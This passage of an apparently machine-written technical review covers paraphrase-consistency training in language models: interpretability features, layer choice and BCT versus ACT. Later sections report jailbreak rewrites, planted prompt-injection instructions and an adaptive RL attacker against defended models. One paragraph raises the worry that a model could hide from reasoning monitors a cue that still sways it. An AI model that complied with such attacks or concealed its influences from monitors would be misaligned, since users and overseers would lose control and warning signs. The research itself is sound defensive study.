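$$x_{\text{patched}} = x_{\text{para}} - \left(f_{\text{para}} - f_{\text{orig}}\right) d$$

In a single flipped pair, this recovered 28% of the shift in margin, compared with 8% for control features. A 28% recovery on the pleural fluid question would raise its margin from −0.625 to 2.0 and change the answer to yes, but most of the gap to the effusion question's margin would remain.

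The feature also changes little for most rewordings. Across 30 pairs of formal and casual questions, it changed by more than 10 units in only three. Ten comparison features never changed that much.

In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan repeated the patch on 158 flipped pairs. It recovered 45% of the margin shift on average and fully reversed 23 flips, but it recovered less than a quarter of the shift in 43 pairs. Setting the feature to zero for every question cut the flip rate from 15.6% to 10.8%, while doing the same to a control feature of similar strength left it at 15.4%. So the feature seems to cause some of the flips. The numbers 158 and 23 also appear in the MedGemma study, where 23 of 158 test questions flipped before training. This may be a coincidence, but it's a reason to want a replication.

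It is less clear what the feature responds to. *PSF-Med* interprets it as a formality feature, and reports activations of 302 to 386 for "Is there evidence of X?" and at most 50 for "Can you see X?". But the MedGemma study found the opposite pattern, with an activation of 0 for "Is there evidence of pulmonary nodules?" and 185 for "Can you see any lumps in the lungs?".

The evidence that layer 17 is special is also weak. *PSF-Med* reports that feature 3818 predicted flips best there, scoring 0.76 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.58 at layer 10 and 0.59 at layer 25. But if the researchers trained a separate autoencoder for each layer, feature 3818 would be an unrelated direction in each one. If they instead applied the layer-17 autoencoder to other layers, it would fit worse the further they were from layer 17, so the score would probably peak near layer 17 wherever the sensitivity arose.

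### Training on 500 paraphrase pairs

Sadanandan and Behzadan chose layers 15 to 19, the band around the feature, for their main experiment. They trained LoRA matrices on the attention and MLP weights there and did not train the image-processing part of the model. The loss was an equally weighted sum of the symmetric KL divergence between the answers to the two wordings and the cross-entropy on the correct answer, which requires labelled data. The training set was 500 pairs of yes/no questions from MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital.

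They tested the result on 158 other questions from MIMIC-CXR and on 250 from PadChest, a Spanish collection that they hadn't trained on.

| Measure | MIMIC-CXR: before | after | PadChest: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 14.6% | 4.4% | 13.6% | 7.8% |
| Mean margin difference | 1.63 | 0.33 | 1.08 | 0.35 |
| Accuracy | 84.2% | 82.3% | 66.4% | 69.4% |

On MIMIC-CXR, the number of flips fell from 23 to 7, while accuracy hardly changed (133 correct answers before, 130 after). On PadChest, the margin difference fell by two thirds but the flip rate fell by less than half, likely because the model's margins were close to zero on many of these X-rays.

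Matching margins don't imply similar internal states, because the margin is an output. The study nevertheless takes the smaller margin difference as a sign of "substantially more stable internal representations".

### Collapse to always answering yes

The researchers first trained the model with the consistency term alone. After one pass through the data, it answered yes to every question, whatever the X-ray showed, and accuracy fell from 84% to about 50%.

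Giving the same answer to every question would satisfy this loss perfectly, and both sides of the comparison came from the model being trained, so neither was fixed. The loss also pulls hesitant answers towards confident ones, so if the model's confident answers were more often yes, training would have pushed it towards yes. Hejabi and colleagues cite a related finding by Cao and colleagues (2024) that swarm distillation made answers more consistent but lowered overall performance.

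This convergence is useless, since the two pleural questions get the same answer only because every question does. If the network did this by discarding information about the question, the distance and probe tests would both suggest that the paraphrases' representations had merged. The distance between unrelated questions would also collapse, so checking that distance and the model's accuracy would reveal the problem. But the model could instead have left its internal states mostly unchanged and added a large constant in favour of yes near the output. The researchers didn't check which happened.

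With the accuracy term, the model answered yes 76 times and no 82 times, close to the true split of 79 each. It was therefore not giving a constant answer, but it could still be relying too much on the text of the question. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Consistent but Dangerous*, tested this by removing the X-ray. They called an answer dangerous if it was the same for every paraphrase and stayed the same without the image. On 98 questions from MIMIC-CXR, the share of dangerous answers rose from 25.5% in the untrained model to 58.2% after consistency training on layers 15 to 19, and to 78.6% after training all 34 layers.

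These figures overstate the problem, because the dangerous share rises whenever answers become more consistent, even if the model uses the image as much as before. A fairer measure is the share of all answers that stay the same without the image. Calculated from the same counts, it rose from 55% to 65% to 81%. The answer to half of these questions is yes, so even a perfect model would agree about half the time with a model that saw no image and always said yes. The untrained model's 55% is therefore unremarkable, but 81% suggests that training all the layers made the model consistent partly by making it rely less on the X-ray.

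### Every band of layers worked, including the last

Sadanandan and Behzadan then repeated the combined training on different bands of layers and compared the results on 355 validation questions.

| Layers trained | Mean margin difference | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.87 | – |
| 0 to 10 | 0.26 | 86% |
| 5 to 9 (chosen at random) | 0.30 | 84% |
| 0 to 33 (all) | 0.34 | 82% |
| 15 to 19 | 0.38 | 80% |
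| 25 to 33 | 0.70 | 63% |

No flips remained on the validation questions after any of these runs. Those questions were apparently easier than the test questions, since training layers 15 to 19 left seven flips among the 158 test questions.

The ranking of the first four runs is uncertain because the study gives one figure per band, with no range across repeated runs. The bands also differ in size, and the reported parameter counts, 4.8 million for the eleven early layers but 4.4 million for the five middle ones, don't fit identical LoRA matrices in every layer. The fairest comparison is between the two bands of five layers, where layers 5 to 9 did slightly better than layers 15 to 19. The gap between the last nine layers and all the others is much larger and more likely to be real.

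The late run is the most informative about whether training merges the two wordings or corrects the answer late. It trained only layers 25 to 33, so layers 0 to 24 compute exactly what they did before. At layer 24, the states of the two wordings are as far apart as in the untrained model, and feature 3818 differs between them just as much. Yet the flips disappeared and the margin difference fell by 63%. A change in the last quarter of the network can therefore make the answers to true paraphrases match without any earlier merging. The states might still have become alike within those last nine layers. The run also restricted training to those layers, so it doesn't show that unrestricted training would produce a late change. ACT's result with only the second half of the layers has the same limitation.

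When only layers 0 to 10 train, the later layers are unchanged, so the matching answers must result from changes in the states leaving layer 10. The early layers probably don't yet encode what the X-ray shows, so they are unlikely to be adding the right answer to the stream. They could be making the states for "effusion" and "pleural fluid" more alike, which would be merging, or adding a signal that cancels the effect of the wording in later layers while the states stay distinct.

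Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that early training stops the sensitivity from developing. If so, feature 3818 should differ less between wordings after that run. They didn't measure the feature again after training or the distance between the two wordings' states, so this study didn't test merging.

The run on all 34 layers doesn't show where training acts when it can change any layer, because the only reported result is the margin difference, not which layers' LoRA matrices changed the answers. That run also did no better than training the early layers alone. In *PSF-Med*, training all the layers gave a slightly lower flip rate on MIMIC-CXR than training layers 15 to 19 (3.3% against 4.2%), but its accuracy on PadChest was 40.0%, against 82.1% for layers 15 to 19 and 59.0% for the untrained model.

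### Probes that predict disagreement

Two studies of Llama-2-7B, a text-only model with 32 layers, also looked for the parts of the network involved in paraphrase sensitivity. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Semantic Consistency of Large Language Models through Model Editing*, wrote 30 versions of the instruction for each of three tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. The versions are true paraphrases, and the text to be judged stays the same.

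They collected 250 pairs of wordings that got the same answer and 250 that didn't. For each attention head and each MLP, they joined its outputs at the last token of the two prompts into one vector and trained a linear probe on it to predict whether the answers would match. Many probes in layers 11 to 32 did well, while those in the first layers stayed near chance (50%).

They conclude that the early components treat the paraphrases as identical. The probe's chance accuracy doesn't establish that, because two states can be very different without the difference predicting a disagreement. The probe is also badly suited to comparing states, because it adds a score from the first prompt to a score from the second, and no such sum can separate agreement (yes-yes or no-no) from disagreement (yes-no or no-yes). A probe that succeeds has therefore probably found something that goes along with disagreement,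 such as signs that the model is unsure of its answer. Those signs would appear only once an answer has begun to form, which in Rana's models happened around the middle of the network or later. So the layers where the probe succeeds may be the ones where this uncertainty becomes detectable, and the difference in wording could have affected the states in earlier layers.

They then shifted the outputs of the most predictive components towards their average on the consistent pairs. On a task about whether two sentences mean the same thing, accuracy rose from 67.2% to 68.6%, and its standard deviation across wordings fell from 5.4 to 4.5 points. Shifting the same number of random components lowered accuracy to 61.5% and raised the deviation to 10.9 points. The probes therefore identified components that matter for the task. But ordinary fine-tuning on 500 examples did far better than the targeted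 shifts, reaching 80.1% accuracy with a deviation of 2.4 points.

In *LF-Steering*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of probe to whole layers and found it most accurate in layers 17 to 32. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the best layer and strengthened the features that differed most between wordings that got right answers and wordings that got wrong ones. Accuracy on yes/no questions about a passage rose from 46.4% to 66.4%. The same procedure at a random layer gave 58.4%, or 60% of the gain, and strengthening random features at the chosen layer gave 51.1%.

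The method averages the absolute size of each feature's difference between the wordings. This discards the direction of the difference, so the method can't move a bad wording's state towards a good one's. Instead, it strengthens some active features, including one that responds to phrases about finding an answer. This may improve consistency by making the task clearer to the model, but it would leave much of the difference between the wordings in place.

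### Is the place where sensitivity shows the place to train?

In MedGemma, the location of a feature apparently didn't predict which layers were best to train. The feature was at layer 17, but training layers 15 to 19 did no better than training a random band of five earlier layers. Training the late layers worked worst, even though the wrong preferences in *Hallucination-R1* emerged in the late layers.

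This makes sense, because layers 0 to 17 together produce any difference in the state at layer 17. Training any of them could in principle remove the difference, while later layers can only compensate for it. However, an intervention that doesn't change the weights has to act where the difference exists. That may be why setting feature 3818 to zero worked while training the layers around it had no particular advantage.

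Other studies have also found that locating a behaviour in a model is a poor guide to changing it, though none used paraphrases. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examined edits to facts stored in language models. Once the edited layer was known, the results of causal tracing, a form of activation patching, explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in the edits' success.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B on arithmetic while keeping its skill at another task. They compared training every weight, training only the 800 components that mattered most for arithmetic before fine-tuning, and training 800 random components. Training the components that mattered most worked better than training every weight, but no better than training random ones. On a task that involved removing biological knowledge, training the components that mattered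 most had a small advantage, scoring 0.736 against 0.716 for random ones.

They explain this by saying that fine-tuning moves a skill to different components, so a map made before fine-tuning soon goes out of date. Attention components moved much more than MLPs, which would explain why locating components helped more with knowledge. When they used a map of the fine-tuned model to choose which components to train, arithmetic results improved substantially. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (2026) also argues that components located before fine-tuning can misdirect it, and tries to predict what the map will be afterward.

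If this applies to paraphrases, feature 3818 may describe only how MedGemma handled wording before paraphrase training. Matching "pleural fluid" to "effusion" takes medical knowledge, which on Chen and colleagues' account should change less in training than skills do. Responding to a question's framing is closer to a skill. The most common flips in *PSF-Med* came from changes of framing, so features identified before training may be least reliable for the paraphrases that most often flip the answer.

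## Does fine-tuning usually rewrite representations or add a correction on top?

The idea that fine-tuning adds a correction in late layers comes from research on ordinary fine-tuning, which teaches a model a new task or style. Between 2020 and 2024, researchers found that fine-tuned models kept abilities they no longer displayed, and some traced the change to late layers. Newer studies confirm that late layers change most, but suggest that they are often not the most important. None of these researchers trained models on paraphrase pairs or on clean and wrapped prompts.

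### 2020 and 2021: the top layers of BERT

In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned copies of BERT, a 12-layer Google model that reads a whole sentence at once instead of predicting the next word. The three tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering questions about a passage, and parsing (working out the grammatical links between words).

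They took 5,000 tokens in context, measured how similar the tokens' states were to one another in each model, and correlated the similarities in the original with those in the fine-tuned copy. A score of 1 means that training left the pattern unchanged. On Wikipedia sentences, the copy fine-tuned to judge sentences scored 0.84 at its second-to-last layer. The copy fine-tuned for question answering resembled the original up to layer 7, then diverged sharply, and the one fine-tuned for parsing began to diverge at layer 4 or 5.

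The researchers then froze the lower layers to see how many layers had to change. Sentence judging lost little accuracy as long as the last two layers could change. Question answering got worse when only three or fewer layers could change. As with MedGemma's late-layer run, this shows only that late changes can be enough. Parsing needed changes in lower layers too, so how many layers must change depends on the task.

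The fine-tuned copies' states changed much more on inputs like their training data than on Wikipedia sentences, so a comparison on unrelated text would understate the effect of training.

Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, found that fine-tuning moved examples with different labels further apart while largely preserving the original arrangement of the data. If the same happened with paraphrases, questions answered yes would move away from those answered no, and the two pleural questions could end up on the same side without getting closer to each other.

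### 2023: a wrapper around an intact ability

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) argued that fine-tuning usually leaves an ability intact and adds a small transformation on top, which they called a "wrapper". This idea is very close to late correction.

They tested this on small transformers trained on artificial tasks, where they knew what each model had learned. In the main experiment, a model learned to count how often the letter a appeared in a string, with almost no training on counting b. They then fine-tuned it to count b, using strings that each contained exactly one more b than a. The model could therefore get every answer right by counting a, as before, and adding one.

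Fine-tuning seems to have done roughly the latter, adding a correction on top. The model could no longer count a's, but when the researchers deleted 5 to 15 neurons, the old ability returned and the new one declined. Linear probes could also still read the number of a's from the residual stream, even though the model no longer reported it. In cases like this, the researchers could often find the added step in the second half of the network.

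These results came from fine-tuning with a learning rate one hundredth of the original. At one tenth, probes recovered the old count less well. The set-up also favoured a wrapper more than usual, because adding one was enough to fit the training data. Training on paraphrases has no such simple solution unless one style of wording always shifts the margin in the same direction.

The researchers looked for the same effect in models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them on twists again. Before this retraining, one fine-tuned model included twists in 12% of its stories, the same share as a model that had never seen a twist in training. After 30 steps of retraining, the share was 56% for the fine-tuned model and 31% for the other. The faster recovery suggests that the fine-tuned model had kept some of the ability. But nearly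 every percentage in this comparison is a multiple of one sixteenth, so each may be based on about 16 stories, which would make the gap only four stories.

### 2024: going around a feature

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) also found an old ability intact after training, but the correction wasn't confined to late layers. They used direct preference optimisation, the output-level method that Irpan and colleagues tried against sycophancy, to make GPT-2 medium less toxic. Each training example paired a harmless continuation of a sentence with a toxic one.

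Before training, they fitted a probe that recognised toxic comments from the last layer's states with 94% accuracy. They used its direction to find 128 vectors in the model's MLPs that promote toxic words. Each vector has its own neuron, which determines how strongly the MLP adds it to the residual stream.

Training cut the model's toxicity score on provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208, yet every set of weights, including the toxic vectors, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. The neurons attached to the toxic vectors fired less because tiny changes to many MLP vectors in earlier layers had shifted the residual stream that reached them. Adjusting a handful of weights brought the toxicity back to its original level, which confirms that the model could still produce it.

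This differs from both merging and late correction. If training on the pleural questions worked this way, many layers would each shift the "pleural fluid" state slightly, until some component that used to push the answer towards "no" stopped firing. The two wordings could remain easy to tell apart throughout the network, and no single late layer would contain the fix.

Lee and colleagues suspect that their result differs from Jain and colleagues' wrappers because of the loss. Preference training penalises departures from the original model's behaviour, which may favour small changes spread over many layers, while ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty and can make large local changes. Lee and colleagues didn't test this explanation. BCT has no explicit penalty, but its target answers come from the starting model, so it might also favour small changes.

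### 2025 and 2026: the layers that change most

The most extensive follow-up to the BERT studies is *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026), which covers 240 training runs on 15 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Billa compared each model's internal states from before and after fine-tuning at seven depths, first rotating one set to fit the other as closely as possible. In 189 of 190 runs with standard training methods, including LoRA, the states changed more at depths closer to the output.

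Some of that regularity comes from the training methods and the network's architecture. One of the five standard methods froze the bottom half of the network, and another gave earlier layers a lower learning rate. Changes also accumulate in the residual stream. If training makes every layer add one extra unit in the same direction, the total change is 6 units after layer 6 and 24 after layer 24, even though each layer contributed equally. The measured change will therefore rise with depth unless the stream itself grows as fast.

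Billa tested another explanation, that later layers receive larger weight updates. A control run rescaled the updates so every layer's weights changed by the same proportion. For ordinary next-word training, the slope of change against depth then rose from 0.21 to 0.30 in OPT-125M but fell from 0.13 to zero in Pythia-160M. In the larger Pythia-1.4B, it was 0.27 under the same control. Update size explains the pattern in some models but not others. The control doesn't remove the accumulation of changes from earlier layers, so a slope that remains doesn't show that late layers produce most of the change.

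Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared published models before and after instruction training. In OLMo2-32B, the similarity between the two versions, scored from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 of 64 and then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. They then applied LoRA to different parts of the smaller OLMo2-7B. Training only the middle 60% of layers gave 37.5% accuracy on school maths problems, compared with 28% when they trained every layer. Training only the bottom fifth did worse, and so did training only the top fifth, where instruction training had changed the larger model most.

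*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* found a similar mismatch across many models.

*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025) reports that weight changes grew towards the upper layers, but changes in the middle layers correlated best with performance gains.

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) measured importance more directly. They fine-tuned four models of up to 7 billion parameters on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They estimated the importance of each connection between components by calculating how the answer would change if that connection carried activations from a prompt with the key information masked out. The models' internal states changed most in roughly the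 last tenth of the layers, but the size of a layer's change was only weakly related to its importance.

Their importance scores measure which components the fine-tuned model depends on for the task, which may not be the ones training improved. A component that was essential both before and after training would score highly even if it hadn't changed at all. The weak relationship is therefore unsurprising, but it means that the largest changes can't be used to locate the source of the improvement.

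### What a probe can and cannot show

The claim that old abilities survive fine-tuning rests largely on probes, and a high probe score can overstate what a network has learned. Merchant and colleagues trained probes for eight properties of language, such as parts of speech. The part-of-speech probe scored 97.5 on the original BERT and between 96.0 and 97.4 on the three fine-tuned copies. It also scored 83.9 on an untrained BERT with random weights. Probe scores therefore need a baseline, because a probe can learn a lot by itself from whatever representations it is given.

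Even a probe score well above the baseline shows only that information is available, not that the model uses it. In earlier tests, models fine-tuned to judge sentence pairs often relied on shortcuts, such as counting shared words. Grammar could still be read from their states, so Merchant and colleagues suggest that the models kept it without always using it. The same could happen with wording. If a probe can tell "effusion" questions from "pleural fluid" questions after consistency training, the difference may still affect the answer, or it may have no effect, like x₂ under the Keep rule.

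A probe can also work almost perfectly on the prompts its designer chose and fail on others. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained two LoRA versions of each of five models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers, then used linear probes to tell the two versions' activations apart. The probes were scored by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random example from one group above a random example from the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best probes scored at least 0.9997 on the original questions, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases of held-out questions.

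Zolfaghari concludes that the probes depended heavily on the questions' surface wording, but other results in the study make this doubtful. In four of the five models, the probes scored above 0.99 on exam questions about unrelated subjects, and it would be odd for them to work on a new subject but fail when a word is replaced with a synonym. The amount of rewording also made almost no difference. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.587 with synonyms, 0.593 with a new sentence structure and 0.579 after translation into another language and back.

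Differences between the training runs may be a better explanation. Zolfaghari had lost the original computing environment and warns that the models in the paraphrase test may have used different LoRA settings. A probe fitted to one pair of fine-tuned models could fail on another pair regardless of wording. This possibility is supported by a control experiment in which probes could also distinguish two LoRA versions trained on data unrelated to honesty, scoring about 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onward. Fine-tuning leaves a detectable trace, and a probe may pick up that trace instead of the property it was meant to find.

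### Is the wording still readable after consistency training?

No published study appears to have trained a model for output-level consistency and then probed whether the wording, or the added cue, could still be read from its representations. The experiment wouldn't be difficult. It could use questions in two styles, such as "Is there X?" and "Is there any sign of X?", and compare the original model with a consistency-trained copy. Another copy, fine-tuned on the same questions without the consistency loss, would show how much of any difference comes from fine-tuning in general.

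1. At each layer of each model, train a probe on the state at the last token to predict the style of the question.
2. Test the probe on questions about medical findings that it hasn't seen, and on new phrasings of each style. The two styles should have the same number of tokens, so that the probe can't use length.
3. Compare its accuracy with that of a probe trained on shuffled labels.
4. Move a state along the direction the probe found, by the usual difference between the two styles, and measure the change in the margin.

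If training merges the representations of paraphrases, the probe's accuracy should fall towards the shuffled baseline in the consistency-trained copy but not in the other two. If the accuracy stays high, the fourth step helps to show whether the difference still affects the answers. A shift that moves the margin in the untrained model but not in the consistency-trained one would suggest that the trained model still represents the style but its answers no longer depend on it. The shift has to be small. When Zolfaghari tried to change answers this way, shifts as large as the activations often produced strings of repeated words, so the experiment couldn't show whether the probe's direction affected the answers.

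After output training, a model's answers to wrapped prompts are an unreliable guide to whether it still represents the cue. BCT's targets are the model's answers to clean prompts, which never mention the cue, so the loss discourages "You said you like A, but the answer is B" as well as a plain "A". Some researchers worry that a model could learn to stop mentioning a cue that still influences it. The cue would remain in its internal states, but anyone monitoring its written reasoning would lose a warning sign.

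### From ordinary fine-tuning to consistency training

Like most of Gautam and colleagues' tests, the studies of ordinary fine-tuning compare one prompt's state before and after training. Such a comparison still limits how much two paraphrases can have merged. Let a and b be the states of two paraphrases at some layer before training, and a′ and b′ their states afterwards. Then

$$\big|\,\|a'-b'\| - \|a-b\|\,\big| \;\le\; \|a'-a\| + \|b'-b\|$$

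The distance between two paraphrases' states can't change by more than the total distance those states move during training. So if training barely moves the states in the middle layers, it can't merge paraphrases that started far apart there.

But paraphrases are often already close together. Suppose unrelated questions are 100 units apart at some layer and two paraphrases are 10 apart. Moving each paraphrase 5 units towards the other would merge them completely, yet no distance between unrelated questions would change by more than 10%. A similarity score computed over varied texts, like the one Zhao and colleagues used, could stay very high. Their finding that middle layers barely change is therefore compatible with paraphrases merging completely in those layers.

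The loss also affects where a model changes. In eight of Billa's nine main models, change tended to be more concentrated near the output when the new training objective was further from the original one. BCT trains a model to predict text it wrote itself, which is close to ordinary next-word prediction, so its changes might be spread more evenly than those from a loss on yes/no margins. Nobody seems to have measured this.

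SimCSE, one of the objectives Billa tested, resembles activation-level training more closely. It trains a model to produce similar vectors for two noisy passes over the same sentence, and different vectors for different sentences. In GPT-2 medium, the amount of change rose more steeply with depth under SimCSE (slope 0.87) than under next-word training (0.47). A loss that compares internal states can therefore still change the model most near the output. However, SimCSE compares only the final vector, while ACT gives every layer its own target.

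Jain and colleagues found that a little further training could quickly revive an ability that fine-tuning had hidden. This suggests another way to look for a wrapper in a consistency-trained model. If consistency training only covers up the old sensitivity to wording, a short run of unrelated fine-tuning might make the model's answers flip between paraphrases again. That would show that the consistency is fragile, but not where in the model the fix is, since the distributed change in GPT-2 was easy to undo as well.

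## Does internal merging make consistency hold on new wordings?

The practical argument for merging is that it should generalise to questions not covered in training, whereas a late correction might work only for the kinds of wording in the training data. But generalising doesn't strictly require merging, as the Keep rule showed in the two-number model.

In May 2026, Shah and colleagues came closest to testing this. They trained each of five reasoning models on the same pairs of prompts, once with BCT and once with ACT. The models trained with ACT usually held up better against attacks that weren't in the training data. The researchers link this to ACT's effect on internal states, but the two methods also train on different parts of the text, which could explain the result equally well.

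### The pairs and the tests

In the jailbreak experiments, each training pair consisted of a plain harmful request and a rewrite that had got an untrained model to comply. These rewrites fall somewhere between wrapped prompts and true paraphrases. Each model trained on about 100 pairs, plus 100 harmless prompts paired with themselves. The fixed test used 98 other harmful requests, each rewritten.

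The other experiments concerned prompt injection, in which someone plants an instruction in text that a user asks the model to process. They used 500 pairs of clean and wrapped prompts, again with an equal number of harmless prompts.

Shah and colleagues tested every model against fixed attacks prepared in advance and against an adaptive attacker. The attacker was a small language model trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks that work on one particular defended model. It had eight attempts at each prompt-injection case and up to 40 at each harmful request, and a single success counted as breaking the case. The fixed attacks test whether consistency holds on known wordings, while the attacker searches for wordings where it fails.

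### Rewritten harmful requests

The table gives the percentage of harmful requests on which an attack succeeded.

| Model | Fixed rewrites: untrained | BCT | ACT | Adaptive attacker: untrained | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2 | 51.0 | 2.4 | 100 | 36 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 | 18.4 | 0.0 | 100 | 30 | 0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5 | 14.3 | 11.2 | 88 | 57 | 33 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 97 | 15 | 0 |
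| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 94 | 1 | 1 |

On the fixed rewrites, ACT did far better on the two Qwen models and slightly better on Gemma. BCT did slightly better on Phi-4-reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, although the paper's text describes ACT's remaining failure rate as "uniformly lower". Those two gaps are only about one request and four requests, so they may be due to chance. Against the adaptive attacker, ACT did better on four models and tied on GPT-OSS-20B.

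The adaptive attacker didn't always succeed more often than the fixed rewrites. Against the BCT version of Qwen3-1.7B, it succeeded on 36% of requests with up to 40 attempts each, while the fixed rewrites succeeded on 51% with one attempt. The attacker had trained on only 15 requests, and what it learned didn't always work on others. Against the BCT version of Phi-4-reasoning, it succeeded on 67% of those 15 requests and 6% of the other 85. Against the ACT version, it succeeded on none. The 6% figure therefore understates the weaknesses BCT left in Phi.

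### Planted instructions

For prompt injection, the fairest comparison uses AlpacaFarm, a set of instruction-following tasks, because the fixed attacks and the adaptive attacker both used it.

| Model | Fixed attacks: untrained | BCT | ACT | Adaptive attacker: untrained | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.7 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 100.0 | 80.6 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.8 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 96.3 | 94.4 | 59.3 |
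| Gemma-4-E4B | 76.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 100.0 | 98.1 | 96.3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 90.6 | 17.8 | 34.2 | 90.9 | 42.6 | 49.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.3 | 27.6 | 39.3 | 100.0 | 57.4 | 37.0 |

Qwen3-8B is the clearest case of consistency not carrying over to new wordings. After BCT, fixed attacks almost never worked, but the adaptive attacker succeeded nearly as often as before training. ACT did much better, but the adaptive attacker still succeeded in most cases.

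On GPT-OSS-20B, BCT did better than ACT on all three fixed benchmarks but worse against the adaptive attacker. The gap on the fixed benchmarks was widest on Open-Prompt-Injection, where 4.4% of attacks succeeded after BCT and 29.6% after ACT. The adaptive attacker succeeded on 57.4% of cases after BCT and 37.0% after ACT.

That reversal has two weak points. After ACT, the attacker's eight attempts did no better than the average fixed attack on the same benchmark (39.3%), so the attacker can't have found the wordings the model handles worst. The BCT model was also more useful under attack. In 68.5% of cases, it ignored the planted instruction and did the user's task in at least one of the eight attempts, compared with 39.8% for both the ACT model and the untrained model.

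Phi-4-reasoning and Gemma-4-E4B were exceptions to ACT's lead. BCT did better on Phi, but it cut the model's accuracy on ordinary tasks without attacks from 69.6% to 6.7%. On Gemma, neither method gave real protection from the adaptive attacker.

### Replacing the model's reasoning

Shah and colleagues then asked at what point in its response each model commits to refusing. For rewrites on which the untrained model had complied, they copied its reasoning, which concluded that complying was fine, into the defended model's reasoning section. The defended model then wrote only the final answer.

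The ACT versions of all five models refused at least 98% of the time, while the BCT versions of most models followed the replaced reasoning and complied. On Qwen3-8B, the researchers also left the reasoning unfinished so that the ACT model could continue it. The model continued in the same direction for another 342 tokens on average before changing course, and refused 95% of the time. When the researchers also supplied the first sentence of a compliant answer, the model refused all 82 requests.

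They infer that ACT determines the refusal before reasoning begins. This is plausible, because ACT trains the states at the prompt's closing tokens. Replacing the reasoning doesn't change those states, and every later token can attend to them. BCT's training examples always paired a refusal with reasoning that led to it, so a BCT model may have learned to base its answer on the reasoning.

The 342 tokens are harder to explain this way, because it isn't clear why a model already set to refuse would extend the case for complying. ACT also changed weights that act on every token, so it may simply have made the model more likely to refuse at any point.

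"Before reasoning begins" refers to a position in the text, not a depth in the network. The test would give the same result whether the refusal formed at the closing tokens in an early layer or a fairly late one.

### A single direction for refusal

They also looked for a simple description of what ACT had changed. For each layer ℓ, they averaged the difference between the ACT model's state and the untrained model's state at the closing tokens, over the training jailbreaks, and scaled it to length 1:

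$$d_\ell = \frac{\Delta_\ell}{\|\Delta_\ell\|}, \qquad \Delta_\ell = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h^{(\text{ACT})}_\ell(x) - h^{(\text{base})}_\ell(x)\right]$$

They then added a multiple of this direction to the untrained model's states in later layers, or subtracted it from the ACT model's. On Qwen3-8B with a multiple of 10, adding the direction raised the untrained model's refusal rate on jailbreaks from about 1% to 100%, and subtracting it lowered the ACT model's from 96% to 1%. The untrained model also refused 21% of harmless prompts at that strength. At half the strength, it refused no harmless prompts, but it refused only 61% of jailbreaks.

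The result only partly replicated. Qwen3-1.7B showed the same trade-off, but it refused 56% of harmless prompts. Adding the direction made the other three models refuse more jailbreaks, but subtracting it had no effect on Gemma, and some of Phi's responses were empty. For GPT-OSS-20B, a manual check confirmed only the effect of adding the direction.

On the Qwen models, moving the state along one direction is enough to produce most of the defence. This is weaker than merging, because adding the same vector to the states of two rewrites leaves the distance between them unchanged. In the two-number model, adding 3 to x₁ turns both (−1, 3) and (−1, 2) into a yes without changing x₂. ACT may have done more than this, since its loss penalises differences in every direction, but the refusals don't seem to depend on any further change. The experiment didn't extract a matching direction from the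 BCT models, so it can't show whether they have one.

### Output training that carried over

Flip-Flop Consistency carried over well to new templates and datasets. When Hejabi and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-3B on 11 classification datasets, average agreement between templates (pairwise consistency) rose by 11.62 points, from about 67% to 78%, and average F1 rose by 8.94 points. Swarm distillation lowered agreement by 0.38 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, Flip-Flop Consistency raised agreement by 14.21 points and F1 by 7.98.

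The simplest part of the method, training every template towards the majority answer without the divergence terms, produced most of the gain, raising agreement by 11.68 points. Agreement was sometimes higher than correctness. On WinoGrande, which tests what a pronoun refers to, the trained Llama model's answers agreed 98.9% of the time, but its F1 was only 66.8.

The researchers tested transfer in two ways:

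- **New datasets.** They trained Qwen2.5-3B on one dataset and tested it on the others, which gave 80 combinations. Agreement rose in 64 of them and F1 in 74, with average gains of 7.49 and 7.61 points. They left out three datasets as training sources because the method had worked poorly on them.
- **New templates.** On four datasets they trained on some templates and tested on five others. Agreement and F1 on the unseen templates generally rose as the number of training templates grew, with a small dip on one dataset.

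The researchers also measured the final-layer state just before the answer. Average cosine similarity between templates of the same question rose on 10 of 11 datasets, by 0.040 on average. On WinoGrande it rose from 0.805 to 0.975. Output-level training on reworded prompts can bring final states closer, whereas BCT on wrapped prompts moved them further apart in Gemma 3 4B. But the shared answer could account for the increased similarity, as in Rana's models, and they report nothing for earlier layers.

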